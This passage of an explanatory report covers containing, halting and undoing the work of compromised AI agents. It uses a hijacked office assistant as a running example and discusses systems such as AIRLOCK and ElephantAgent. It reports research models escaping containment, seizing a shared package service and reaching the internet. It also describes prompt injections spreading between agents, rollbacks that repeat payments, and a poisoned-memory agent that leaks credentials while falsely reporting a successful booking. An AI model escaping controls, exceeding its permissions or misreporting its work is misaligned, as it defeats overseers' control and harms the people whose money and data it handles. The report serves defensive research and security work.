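The paper concludes that the incident does not show that containment is inherently ineffective. This is fair, since all three principles are decades old and a better design could have followed them more closely. But after an escape, it is easy to identify which principle was broken. The incident also involved previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which a firm cannot just choose to avoid. The incident is strong evidence against relying on a single barrier, especially a large shared service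 with many functions.

A later incident gives the objection some further support. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September 2026, after OpenAI had begun strengthening its controls, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering, and that the kill switch failed.

In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) compares the OpenAI case with three much simpler failures at Anthropic, where models reached real organisations' systems during a hacking exercise run by another company. The prompt described an offline simulation, but the environment had live internet access, so the models did not have to break out. Siddik concludes that the test environment is part of the security boundary.

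The office assistant is easier to contain than the agents in these tests, which could run code on a general-purpose computer, because the assistant needs only a few narrow tools. If it can pay an invoice only by submitting an amount and a supplier's number, a hijacked model has few opportunities to look for software flaws. This advantage disappears if the firm gives the assistant a command line for convenience.

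### How long the response took

The incident also shows how long detection and response can take. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert about the tests on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the package service. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

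The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Shutdown was also slow. A firm can't shut down an agent completely unless it knows where every copy is. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

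OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That system was not running on these tests. The estimate also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI studied the incident and then made the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new barriers designed to prevent one compromised task or supporting service from giving access on its own to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also removed vulnerable shared services and reduced permanent privileges. In October it announced offline environments for training and testing its frontier models, and it had its strongest models attack them to find weaknesses. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened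 virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the findings. It is better for a developer to find such gaps in its own tests, but the findings also confirm that capable models can still discover them.

OpenAI's *Control Room* also shortens the response time, with a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. A monitor sends Control Room the identity of a job that should stop. When the job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, which takes time to update. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it controls.

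The 35 seconds cover only the shutdown itself, not detection or the decision to stop. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The whole process could therefore take about an hour. At the office assistant's $800 an hour, a thief could take about $800 in that time, only about $8 of it during the 35-second shutdown.

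Automatic shutdown can remove the wait for a human decision when the signal is clear. OpenAI's training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The training environment should have no internet connection, so such a signal is unlikely to have an innocent explanation. Automatic shutdown would be harder to apply to a firm's office assistant, because almost everything a thief wants it to do resembles its normal work.

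Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and the company has separate arrangements for the services it provides to customers. A firm that runs its assistant on an OpenAI model would still need its own way to cut off the assistant's access to the firm's bank account and files.

### The cost in lost usefulness

The fifth condition, that the limits do more good than harm, depends on the agent's work. A cap of $1,000 a day would stop the assistant from paying a genuine $1,800 invoice. Accepting mail only from known senders would block many attacks, but also enquiries from new customers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards, but notes that this works poorly for recurring tasks. An assistant that updates a calendar every day would have to request access every day.

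OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and reported substantial delays to its research. A small firm could use simpler measures, but it would still have to spend time setting up and maintaining the limits on its agents.

The limits can have little effect on ordinary work when they fit the tasks. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, agents completed 98% of ordinary tasks with the strict monitor and 100% without it. The team also tested the monitor with two real open models. The larger, Qwen2.5-7B, completed 99% of ordinary tasks either way. The smaller, Qwen2.5-1.5B, completed 71% with the monitor and 50% without it, because the monitor blocked the model's own unauthorised actions. The sample was small, and the tasks were short with rules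 written to suit them, so the limits would probably reduce task completion more in open-ended work. CaMeL's much larger drop in task completion on AgentDojo shows how much strict rules can interfere when they fit the tasks badly.

Containment can also make an agent more useful by reducing the need for supervision. Huang and Zhou give the example of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, whose sandbox makes it reasonable to let the agent work without asking for approval at every step.

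A firm can roughly compare the cap's costs and benefits. With the original payment limit of 5,000 dollars and no cap, a hijacked assistant could lose 50,000 dollars before shutdown. The cap reduces this to 1,000 dollars. If the chance of such an attack succeeding is 10% a year, the cap saves up to 4,900 dollars a year on average. Suppose staff spend ten minutes on each of 250 working days making the payments that the cap blocks, at 30 dollars an hour. That costs 1,250 dollars a year, so the cap is worth having.

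If a better model reduces the chance to 1%, the average saving falls to at most 490 dollars, and the firm might reasonably choose a higher cap. It would still want some cap if losing 50,000 dollars could put it out of business, and it would have to allow for its 1% estimate being wrong.

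## Stopping the spread from one agent to others

Limits on the office assistant's own payments and files do not control what other agents do with its work. Suppose the firm adds a bookkeeping agent, which pays suppliers from a schedule that the assistant writes. A dishonest supplier plants text that makes the assistant mark an undelivered 1,800-dollar order as delivered. The bookkeeping agent then pays the supplier, although nobody attacked that agent and neither agent exceeded its permissions.

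### Why narrow permissions are not enough

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this kind of risk, because permissions that look harmless individually can be harmful when chained together. For example, an agent that cannot open a sensitive file may still be able to approve someone else's access to it.

An independent policy check before execution can block harmful actions that a compromised agent has approved, but it does not repair the agent. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested a team in which one agent gathers information, a second reviews it and a third acts. A compromised reviewer forged approvals for harmful tasks, all of which went ahead without the check and none with it. The reviewer remained compromised in every trial, so it could still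 have approved anything the policy allowed. Signed approvals did not help once the attacker had the signing key, because a signature proves who approved an action, not that the action is permitted.

### How readily agents pass on an attack

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker needs no access to the channels between agents, because a compromised agent passes the attack on in its ordinary messages. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna had private memories and could not message one another, and their users only exchanged ordinary files. An attack still reached 60–80% of these assistants, through chains of up to eight hand-offs.

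*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The researchers gave one agent in a team of six an idea to spread, and found that harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. They also tested one harmful idea on a range of models, and GPT-5.4 and two Claude models resisted it. A short warning in an agent's instructions gave near-total immunity. The two studies used different attacks and tasks, so their rates are not comparable. A warning is also a learned defence, so an adaptive attacker may be able to get around it.

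Agents seem to be more vulnerable when they inherit work that is already under way. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, had agents continue another agent's unsafe work in 20 scenarios. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. The rates were also 5–45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harm directly. A model that refuses a harmful request may therefore still continue a colleague's harmful work. (The researchers generated the unsafe work with a modified model, so the figures do not show how often this would happen by itself.)

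Agents need even less persuasion to accept a false fact. In a smart-home test described below, language models accepted a corrupted calendar booking in every run. A warning about suspicious instructions would hardly help, because the booking contained none.

### Three responses to an alert

If staff discover that the payment schedule is false, they can stop the assistant, stop every agent, or stop only the work that used the schedule. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a system for the third option and compared it with the other two.

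One of their tests used a smart-home service. A planning agent supplied a device schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and operated a lamp, while an unrelated agent controlled two other devices. The late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then, 7 bad lamp commands had typically run and another 13 could still be prevented, the first of which was due 7.6 seconds later. The table gives averages over five runs.

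| Response to the late alert | Bad lamp commands after the alert | Answers based on bad data | Commands from the unrelated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty output at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the faulty agent's outgoing links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| AIRLOCK, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
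| AIRLOCK, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Stopping the source came too late because the assistant had already read the schedule. Cancelling queued commands would not have been enough either. Across seven other workflows, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable actions when the alert came, and the other 75 would come from work that had not yet started.

Stopping the team did as well as full quarantine here because the damage stayed within one team. In other workflows, many of which let bad data cross between teams, stopping the team prevented all further harm in only 15 of 54 runs.

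The row on outgoing links represents G-Safeguard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a defence for teams of agents that talk in rounds. After each round, a neural network examines the messages, flags suspicious agents and cuts their outgoing links from the next round on. The comparison tested only the cutting, using an alert that named the original source, whereas G-Safeguard's own detector might have flagged the assistant later. But *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents misled by an attacker keep spreading the harm after a defence has dealt with the attacker. By the third round, attack success was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defence treated only the attacker than when it treated the misled agents too.

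### How AIRLOCK finds the affected work

AIRLOCK runs on top of EdgeCitadel, a system that places a supervising program on each computer, or site. Agents must send every message and action through this program, and they never hold the passwords themselves. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's permissions can only shrink:

permissions(child) ⊆ permissions set by the administrator for that agent ∩ permissions(parent)

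If the office assistant cannot pay invoices, an agent it starts cannot pay them either, even if the administrator normally allows that agent to pay. Each task also has a time limit and a quota.

These rules limit what each agent may do. To track the information passed between agents, each supervising program keeps an ordered record of who wrote and who read each message or file. A central coordinator combines these records into a provenance graph, with arrows from each input to the work that used it.

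When an alert identifies a faulty output, AIRLOCK marks it as tainted and follows the arrows forward. Any work made using that output after it became tainted is also tainted, and the same rule applies to later work. Suppose the assistant adds the false delivery at 10:00, and the bookkeeping agent reads the schedule at 9:00 and again at 11:00. Only the payments it prepares from the second reading are tainted. A cash-flow report based on those payments is tainted as well, although its author never saw the schedule.

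Taint tracking, like information-flow control, errs on the side of marking too much. AIRLOCK assumes that an agent used everything it received, unless the agent declares otherwise. A firm worried about hijacking should probably ignore such declarations. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) adopts a similar rule because no general method can decide whether something a model read influenced its later decisions. Searching for copied text would miss a lot because, as Cai and Wen (2026) explain in *Ghost in the Agent*, influence can survive rewording, shape a decision or return through memory.

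In a trial with three coding agents, three outdated texts led AIRLOCK to mark 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating marked material according to how an agent would use it. The system links summaries of a poisoned source to that source and blocks high-risk actions that rely on them. For less risky actions, it may require only a fresh check. On 2,700 synthetic tasks, it succeeded in 95%, counting safe interventions as successes, but chose exactly the right response in only 73%.

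### Full quarantine and the minimum cut

AIRLOCK's default response is full quarantine. It pauses all tainted work still running, stops that work from sending anything, and holds every tainted file and pending action, while other agents continue working.

The alternative is to let some tainted work continue and block only its routes to actions that matter. AIRLOCK chooses which routes to block by calculating a minimum cut. A cut is a set of connections in a network whose removal leaves no path from a starting point to a destination. If blocking each connection carries a penalty, the minimum cut is the cut with the lowest total penalty.

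Suppose the network has four nodes: the hijacked office assistant, the bookkeeping agent, a purchasing agent and the bank. Each connection is weighted by the hours of legitimate work the firm would lose by stopping it.

| Connection | Cost |
|---|---|
| Assistant → bookkeeping | 6 |
| Assistant → purchasing | 2 |
| Bookkeeping → purchasing | 1 |
| Bookkeeping → bank | 3 |
| Purchasing → bank | 5 |

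Every cut separates the agents that tainted data may still reach from the rest, so there are four possibilities to compare:

| Agents that tainted data may reach | Connections to stop | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Assistant → bookkeeping, assistant → purchasing | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Assistant and bookkeeping | Assistant → purchasing, bookkeeping → purchasing, bookkeeping → bank | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 |
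| Assistant and purchasing | Assistant → bookkeeping, purchasing → bank | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| All three | Bookkeeping → bank, purchasing → bank | 3 + 5 = 8 |

The minimum cut has a total weight of 6. This cut stops the bookkeeping agent from making payments or passing anything to purchasing, but lets it continue its other work.

This cut is useless if the commands arrive too late. Suppose the bookkeeping agent could act on the schedule in 1.5 seconds, but a stop command takes 2 seconds to reach its computer. AIRLOCK counts a stop only if

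time now + planning allowance + command delay < earliest time of the action

so it rules out both stops on the bookkeeping agent's computer. If commands reach the other computers in time, the cheapest remaining cut stops the assistant's two outgoing connections, at a cost of 8. The planning allowance was 50 milliseconds in the tests, and the assumed delay was normally 400 milliseconds.

In practice, the calculation is more complicated because one switch, such as revoking a password, may stop several connections at once. Finding the least disruptive set of switches is then hard in general. If each switch belongs to a single agent or destination, and the sets of connections stopped by the switches there are nested, a standard method finds the exact answer in well under a millisecond.

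The estimates of lost work are rough guesses. In the main tests, they had almost no correlation (0.13) with the computing work actually lost. A bad estimate can make AIRLOCK stop more honest work than necessary, but the cut still blocks every path to the protected actions.

The firm also has to list the actions that need protection. In the smart-home service, the list covered device commands but not answers to users. The minimum cut therefore let the assistant keep answering users after the late alert, and the bad data affected every answer. Full quarantine would have been better for a firm whose staff rely on such answers.

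### Why the holds stay until every site confirms

Sending a stop command does not prove that anything has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how two sites can look empty while a message is travelling between them. The assistant's computer reports that nothing is waiting to go out, then sends a message. The bookkeeping agent's computer reports that nothing has come in, then receives it. Both reports are true when made, but the message still gets through.

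AIRLOCK deals with this in three steps:

1. At the alert, it applies the cut and temporarily holds anything new from agents that tainted data might reach. If some stops may be late, it also blocks all the exits it can from tainted work.
2. Each site confirms its stops and gives its current position in its own record. The coordinator reads every site's record up to that position and works out the taint again.
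3. If the stops now in force block every path to a protected action, AIRLOCK recalculates the minimum cut and releases the holds it no longer needs.

Releasing the holds earlier would be dangerous because an unread record might show that the bad data had already reached another agent. When Zhan and colleagues left out the holds on some of the agents within reach, bad actions got through in 31 of 400 simulated runs. If a confirmation is missing, AIRLOCK reports the result as indeterminate and releases nothing. Zhu and Wang also use an indeterminate category, so that nobody mistakes a timeout for a successful shutdown.

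In the main tests, confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds, and at most 0.55 seconds in 90% of runs. The formal guarantee begins only once confirmation is complete, so it does not cover a payment sent between the alert and that point.

### Comparison with existing controls

Zhan and colleagues also tested the controls built into A2A, Google's system for passing tasks between agents, and LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent workflows. In the runs below, an agent produced faulty content and an alert correctly named it. A run counted as clean if no tainted action reached a protected destination after the alert. The last column shows the median share of honest work at risk of disruption that finished without being repeated.

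| System | Response | Clean runs | Work kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Cancel the source agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A | Cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| A2A | Block the source's output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Cancel the workflow | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph | Return to an earlier state and run again | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK | Full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK | Minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

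Every failure after cancelling the source agent came from another agent that had read the bad data before the alert. Rolling back to an earlier state with LangGraph eventually finished the legitimate work, but it also repeated 25 external actions, which would have made the firm pay twice if those actions were payments.

The gap between 83% and 100% is weak evidence for the minimum cut. The average difference between matching runs was only 2.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.46). But when every tainted agent kept taking undeclared actions and starting new tasks, the cut kept all the honest work in each of ten runs, while full quarantine kept 54%. Full quarantine needs fewer than half as many control messages, so it seems the better default for a small firm.

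Most of these tests used scripted programs in place of language models. In another 161 smart-home runs with real models and real lamps, neither AIRLOCK mode let through a wrong protected action after the alert. When the error began with the planning agent, full quarantine stopped the assistant from answering at all, while the minimum cut let it answer five of six questions correctly. The results are impressive, but they come from AIRLOCK's developers, and the rival controls were not designed to trace data.

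### What AIRLOCK assumes

These results depend on a true alert that identifies the right source. Real alerts are often false, and a false one would make AIRLOCK stop legitimate work. Alerts may also point to a symptom instead of the cause. In 36 test runs, the alert identified only a bad result further down the chain. AIRLOCK can search backwards for the cause, but in every run it ranked the true source second, behind the symptom. When it acted on the first-ranked candidate, 27 of the 36 runs were clean. It failed in all nine runs of a workflow where the source had also fed other branches.

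The records must also be complete. Wu and colleagues examined publicly available systems for testing agents and found that runs meant to be separate could sometimes communicate. In one system's default set-up, the researchers passed data between two isolated environments over a shared network that nobody had intended as a channel. OpenAI's agents similarly used a shared package service before the Hugging Face intrusion. AIRLOCK cannot trace data through a channel that its supervising programs do not control.

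Even complete records have to arrive in time. Zhan and colleagues ran a workflow of 63 agents on 16, 32 and 63 sites with a single coordinator, which could not keep up. At 63 sites, the records typically reached it 52–91 seconds late. None of the 22 runs across the three sizes reached confirmation, and only one was clean after the alert. AIRLOCK did not falsely report success or release any holds, but it could not stop actions whose records it had not yet read. Its developers say the current design is limited to roughly ten agents on three computers, and suggest splitting the coordinator's work.

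### Where an adaptive attacker would apply pressure

AIRLOCK assumes that faults do not adapt to it. It covers agents misled by injected text, but not attackers who try to evade the system. Its tracing and blocking should still hold up fairly well against new wording, as access rules do.

The alert is probably the weakest point. AIRLOCK's built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in one test, but those faults involved agents that exceeded their permissions or time limits. The false delivery in the payment schedule involves neither. To notice it, the firm needs a person, a check against its own delivery records, or a learned detector, which an adaptive attacker may evade. The attacker can also succeed by delaying the alert until the payment has gone out. If the alert names the wrong source, part of the damage goes untraced.

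An attacker who cannot avoid the alert would try harder to keep the spread out of the records. A firm can make its records easier to complete by giving its agents few ways to communicate and routing all their messages through the supervising programs. It cannot do this for other organisations' agents. If the assistant emails the false schedule to the firm's outside accountant, whose own agent reads it, the firm can trace the schedule only as far as the outgoing email, so someone has to tell the accountant.

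## Undoing what a compromised agent did

Once the firm has stopped the office assistant and any agents that used its work, it still has to repair the damage. It has to try to recover the 1,800 dollars the assistant sent to a thief, and remove the false bank account from the assistant's notes. Some effects take a minute to undo, some need another organisation's help, and some are permanent.

### Four kinds of effect

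| Kind of effect | What the office assistant did | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable local state | Overwrote the payment schedule on the company drive | Restore the previous version |
| Remote effect with a compensating action | Paid a genuine supplier twice | Ask the supplier for a refund |
| Irreversible effect | Let an outsider download the contracts | Warn the people affected and change any exposed passwords |
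| Hidden persistence | Saved a false bank account in its notes, and put a summary of the invoice where a colleague's agent reads it | Find every copy and remove it |

A single action can have some effects that can be undone and others that can't. If the assistant shares the contracts folder, staff can revoke the link, but they can't take back what the outsider has already downloaded. Effects can also become harder to undo over time. Staff can cancel a payment that is still waiting in the firm's queue. Once it has gone out, they need the bank's help, and once the thief has withdrawn the money, even the bank may be unable to recover it.

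*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) calls a change irreversible if the agent has no operation at recovery time that would restore the earlier state from the information it then has. By this definition, reversibility depends partly on record-keeping. When the assistant overwrites a supplier's phone number, restoring the old one takes seconds if it is in a log, but the change is irreversible if nobody kept it.

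El Hamraoui and colleagues consider it enough to rewind a misdirected agent's message history if the agent has only read things and whatever misled it won't do so again. Rewinding repairs the agent but doesn't address any data it disclosed while reading. Requesting a web page or an image counts as reading, but the address can carry stolen data, as it did in the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app.

### Compensating transactions

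Database designers have long had to undo work that other systems have already acted on. One method, the saga, divides a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating transaction, a separate action that makes up for it. If the job fails after step k, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the assistant adds a supplier to its contacts, orders goods and pays for them. To undo this, the firm asks for a refund, cancels the order and then deletes the contact. If it deleted the contact first, it might lose the details it needs for the other two steps.

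Compensation rarely restores the exact earlier situation. A refund may arrive a week late and exclude the bank's fee. Compensation also depends on the recipient's cooperation. A genuine supplier will probably return a duplicate payment, but a thief won't, so compensation works better for errors than for theft.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep stored state between tasks, discusses a system that applies sagas to teams of agents. According to the survey, the system needs a compensating action for every step and enough information to reconstruct the earlier state. It can't undo the leak of a contract, because neither exists in that case.

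El Hamraoui and colleagues use a small language model in their own recovery system to identify which of the agent's changes have an inverse, but the system refers the case to a person if the agent has changed anything. They do not attempt compensation and leave automatic reversal to future work. This caution seems sensible, because a recovery agent that can issue refunds would be a target too. An attacker could send it a false report of a duplicate payment.

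### Why rewinding an agent can repeat the damage

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that it can return to after a crash or a mistake. Returning to a checkpoint doesn't undo actions that affected outside systems, such as a bank transfer. Researchers in distributed systems call this the output-commit problem. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it has to make sure that it will never need to return to a point before the message, because it can't make the recipient go back too.

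Ordinary software can often avoid duplicating actions after a restart by recording each request and resending it exactly. A bank, for example, ignores a repeated payment that carries the same reference number. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) shows why this fails for AI agents. A restored agent rewrites its request from scratch, and the new version may differ slightly. Even with settings meant to remove randomness, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output.

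They tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. After the agent made a payment, they restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before the payment. In all ten trials, the agent then generated a new reference number, so the bank paid again. In ten trials without a restore, the bank never paid twice.

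An outsider could exploit this. Suppose a dishonest supplier runs an online service that the assistant uses to confirm receipts. After each payment, the service returns a malformed reply that crashes the assistant. The framework then restores the assistant, which pays again. The supplier can repeat this several times, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records because it has its own reference number.

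A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. In another test, a manager approved one deletion of customer data. After a rewind, the agent still held the approval but had no memory of using it, and a dishonest employee could direct it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected the reuse. Two attempts are few, but a server that keeps no record of used approvals cannot detect reuse. The attacker here was an insider, though an honest restore could revive an old approval in the same way.

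Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated tool calls and similar faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none of the frameworks guaranteed that an external action would happen exactly once. They propose ACRFence, which would record every irreversible tool call. After the agent was restored to an earlier state, a language model would compare each new call with the record. If the new call meant the same thing as a recorded one, ACRFence would return the old result without repeating the action. If the calls differed in substance, for example in the recipient, it would block the new call until someone explicitly chose to start a new line of work. It would also warn the agent about credentials that had already been used.

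Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or that an attacker could fool it. For payments, the firm could more simply have the payment software calculate the reference number from the supplier's number and the invoice number, so that the reference stays the same however the model words its request. This works because an invoice has a fixed identity. It would be harder to decide whether two differently worded emails are the same email.

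### Deleted text that still affects the model

Even the agent's own state can be difficult to rewind completely. The server running a language model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed, so that it doesn't have to repeat them at every step. After an application deletes a malicious message from its transcript, the server may still have the calculations based on that message.

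*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether this matters. The researchers gave a model text that named an attacker's address as the recipient of a sensitive document. The application then abandoned that line of work and deleted the text, but kept the cache. The model then had to decide where to send the document. The tests covered all 63 combinations of seven open models, three routes for the text and three strengths of wording.

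The model sent the document to the attacker in 25 of the 63 combinations, although by then no request contained the attacker's text. It never did so when Zhang and Yang rebuilt the cache from the cleaned transcript. The 25 were exactly the combinations in which the model followed the text when nobody had deleted it, so the deletion had prevented none of the failures. To rule out an effect of the cache's length, they replaced the attacker's words with the same number of neutral ones, and all 25 failures disappeared.

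Of the seven models, two of the smaller ones failed in all nine of their combinations, and three never failed. Text that mentioned a recipient neutrally, without giving an order, was enough to cause a failure in 7 of 21 combinations.

The fault arises only where a session keeps its cache after abandoning a line of work. Some servers reuse saved calculations only for text in the new request, so they are not affected. A firm that uses a commercial model may not know which kind of cache its provider has, but it can ask, or start a fresh session after any incident.

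A complete rollback has to cover several places at once. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) list these as the files and systems the agent works on, its current context, its session history, its long-term memory and the model's cache. They recommend keeping approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. Otherwise the rollback could erase the evidence staff need for the repair and the record of approvals already used.

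### Finding a clean restore point

If the planted text entered at step k, the firm needs the latest checkpoint from before step k. Finding k is difficult. The assistant's first harmful action is usually easier to spot, but the assistant read the attacker's text before taking that action, so a checkpoint from just before the action may also contain the text.

Ordinary failures show how long the gap can be. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, in which errors rather than attackers caused the failures. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed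 again. (An AI model classified the runs, so the exact numbers are approximate.)

*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a history designed for this search. After each user request, the system saves a copy of the agent's tool descriptions, instructions, transcript and selected files, and calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any of the contents change. It stores the digests in a ledger on separate protected hardware, so an attacker who alters or replaces a saved copy cannot also alter the matching digest.

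In the recovery test, the agent read a notice about a software package, to which the attacker had added a request to include the agent's current work in its next message. ElephantAgent accepted this text because it arrived through a normal tool call. Jin and colleagues then gave the saved history to another model, GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to identify the step at which unwanted instructions had entered. It correctly identified step 3 of 5 in all ten trials, and ElephantAgent restored the copy from step 2. Ten more trials, with the text planted in a local file, gave the same result. The auditing model raised no false alarms in ten clean sessions, and the restoration itself took about two seconds.

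All 20 recoveries depended on a model naming the right step. The digests prove that a saved copy is genuine but not that it is clean, so ElephantAgent will restore a poisoned state if the auditing model names a step that is too late. If the model names one that is too early, the firm loses more legitimate work than necessary. The test was also fairly easy, because the history was short and the injection always entered at the same step. Jin and colleagues assume that the auditor is trustworthy, but it has to read the attacker's text, so an adaptive attacker could try to write text that it overlooks.

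Even a correct restore discards legitimate changes. If the false bank account entered the assistant's notes on the 1st and staff discover it on the 30th, restoring a clean copy loses a month of notes. Some of the restored information may also be dangerous. In another of Jin and colleagues' tests, an attacker with access to the agent's storage replaced its memory with an older, genuine version. That version still listed an outside code reviewer as approved for confidential work, although the organisation had since withdrawn that approval. Without ElephantAgent, the agent sent confidential code to the reviewer in all ten trials. ElephantAgent blocked every attempt.

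A legitimate restore could cause the same problem by bringing back the details of a bank account that a supplier has closed. Staff therefore need to review the changes made after the restore point and reapply the good ones. That is manageable for a small firm's supplier notes, but much harder when an agent has written thousands of entries.

### Repairing work based on the attack

The same text can hijack a restored agent again. If the planted invoice is still in the mailbox, the restored assistant may open it and repeat the attack. El Hamraoui and colleagues suggest giving the restored agent a record of what misled it. Quarantining the invoice before restarting the assistant is safer, because a warning works only if the model follows it.

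Restoring the assistant also doesn't correct work that other agents have based on its output. If the firm traced tainted work while the agents were running, it already has a list of what to check. Staff should make repairs in the order the error spread. Suppose the false account passed from the assistant's notes into a payment schedule, and from there into a cash-flow report. If staff rebuild the report first, they will copy the error from the schedule again. They should withdraw all three, correct the notes, rebuild the schedule and then rebuild the report.

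Ding and colleagues describe a method that first withdraws everything derived from a deleted source, then republishes each item only after validating it and the items it depends on. The method needs a record of what each item was derived from, which agents often lose when they condense their memories. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment on 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, condensing kept a claim but dropped its source's restrictions on how to use it.

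Deleting the false account from the notes does not remove copies stored elsewhere. Ding and colleagues list raw logs, summaries, search indexes, saved prompts, shared memories and learned procedures as places where copies can survive. In one experiment they cite, supposedly forgotten information resurfaced under indirect questioning.

This gives the attacker an advantage. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that one successful path is enough to show that an attack works, but recovery must address every place where the planted information could take effect later. If there are 20 copies and staff have an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they have a 36% chance of finding them all. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well existing methods repair derived information.

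### Identifying a poisoned memory

Staff sometimes know that a memory entry caused the harm but not which one. The assistant may have retrieved several entries before making the payment, and the most suspicious-looking one didn't necessarily cause it.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent retrieves five memories. One looks odd but is harmless, while another looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address. The agent follows the routine-looking memory and leaks the user's credentials, but reports a successful booking. Measures of how unusual or relevant each memory is flag the harmless one.

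A more reliable test is to neutralise one memory, return the agent to the moment before it acted, and run the task again. If the leak disappears, that memory probably caused it. Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison and take a majority vote, because an agent may behave differently between runs. The replay has to use a copy of the tools and their data, or it could send more payments.

Replaying needs at least one extra run per memory for every action under investigation, so 5 memories and 12 actions need 60 runs before any repeats. An investigator probably has time for this after a theft, but an agent helping a user book a flight does not. Pan and colleagues therefore use the replays to train a smaller model that estimates each memory's risk directly. This is faster, but the model is another learned detector, with the weaknesses that adaptive attackers exploit.

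Testing one memory at a time can also miss duplicates. If two entries contain the same false bank account, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear harmless. The investigator would have to test combinations to rule this out, and there are 31 for five memories. For the office assistant, it would be quicker to compare every bank account in the notes with the supplier register.

### Effects that nobody has discovered

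Staff can undo an action only if they know about it. The best places to look for the assistant's actions are records it could not alter, such as bank statements, the mail server's log and the drive's list of shared links. A payment that appears on the bank statement but matches no approved invoice needs explaining, whatever the assistant's own history shows.

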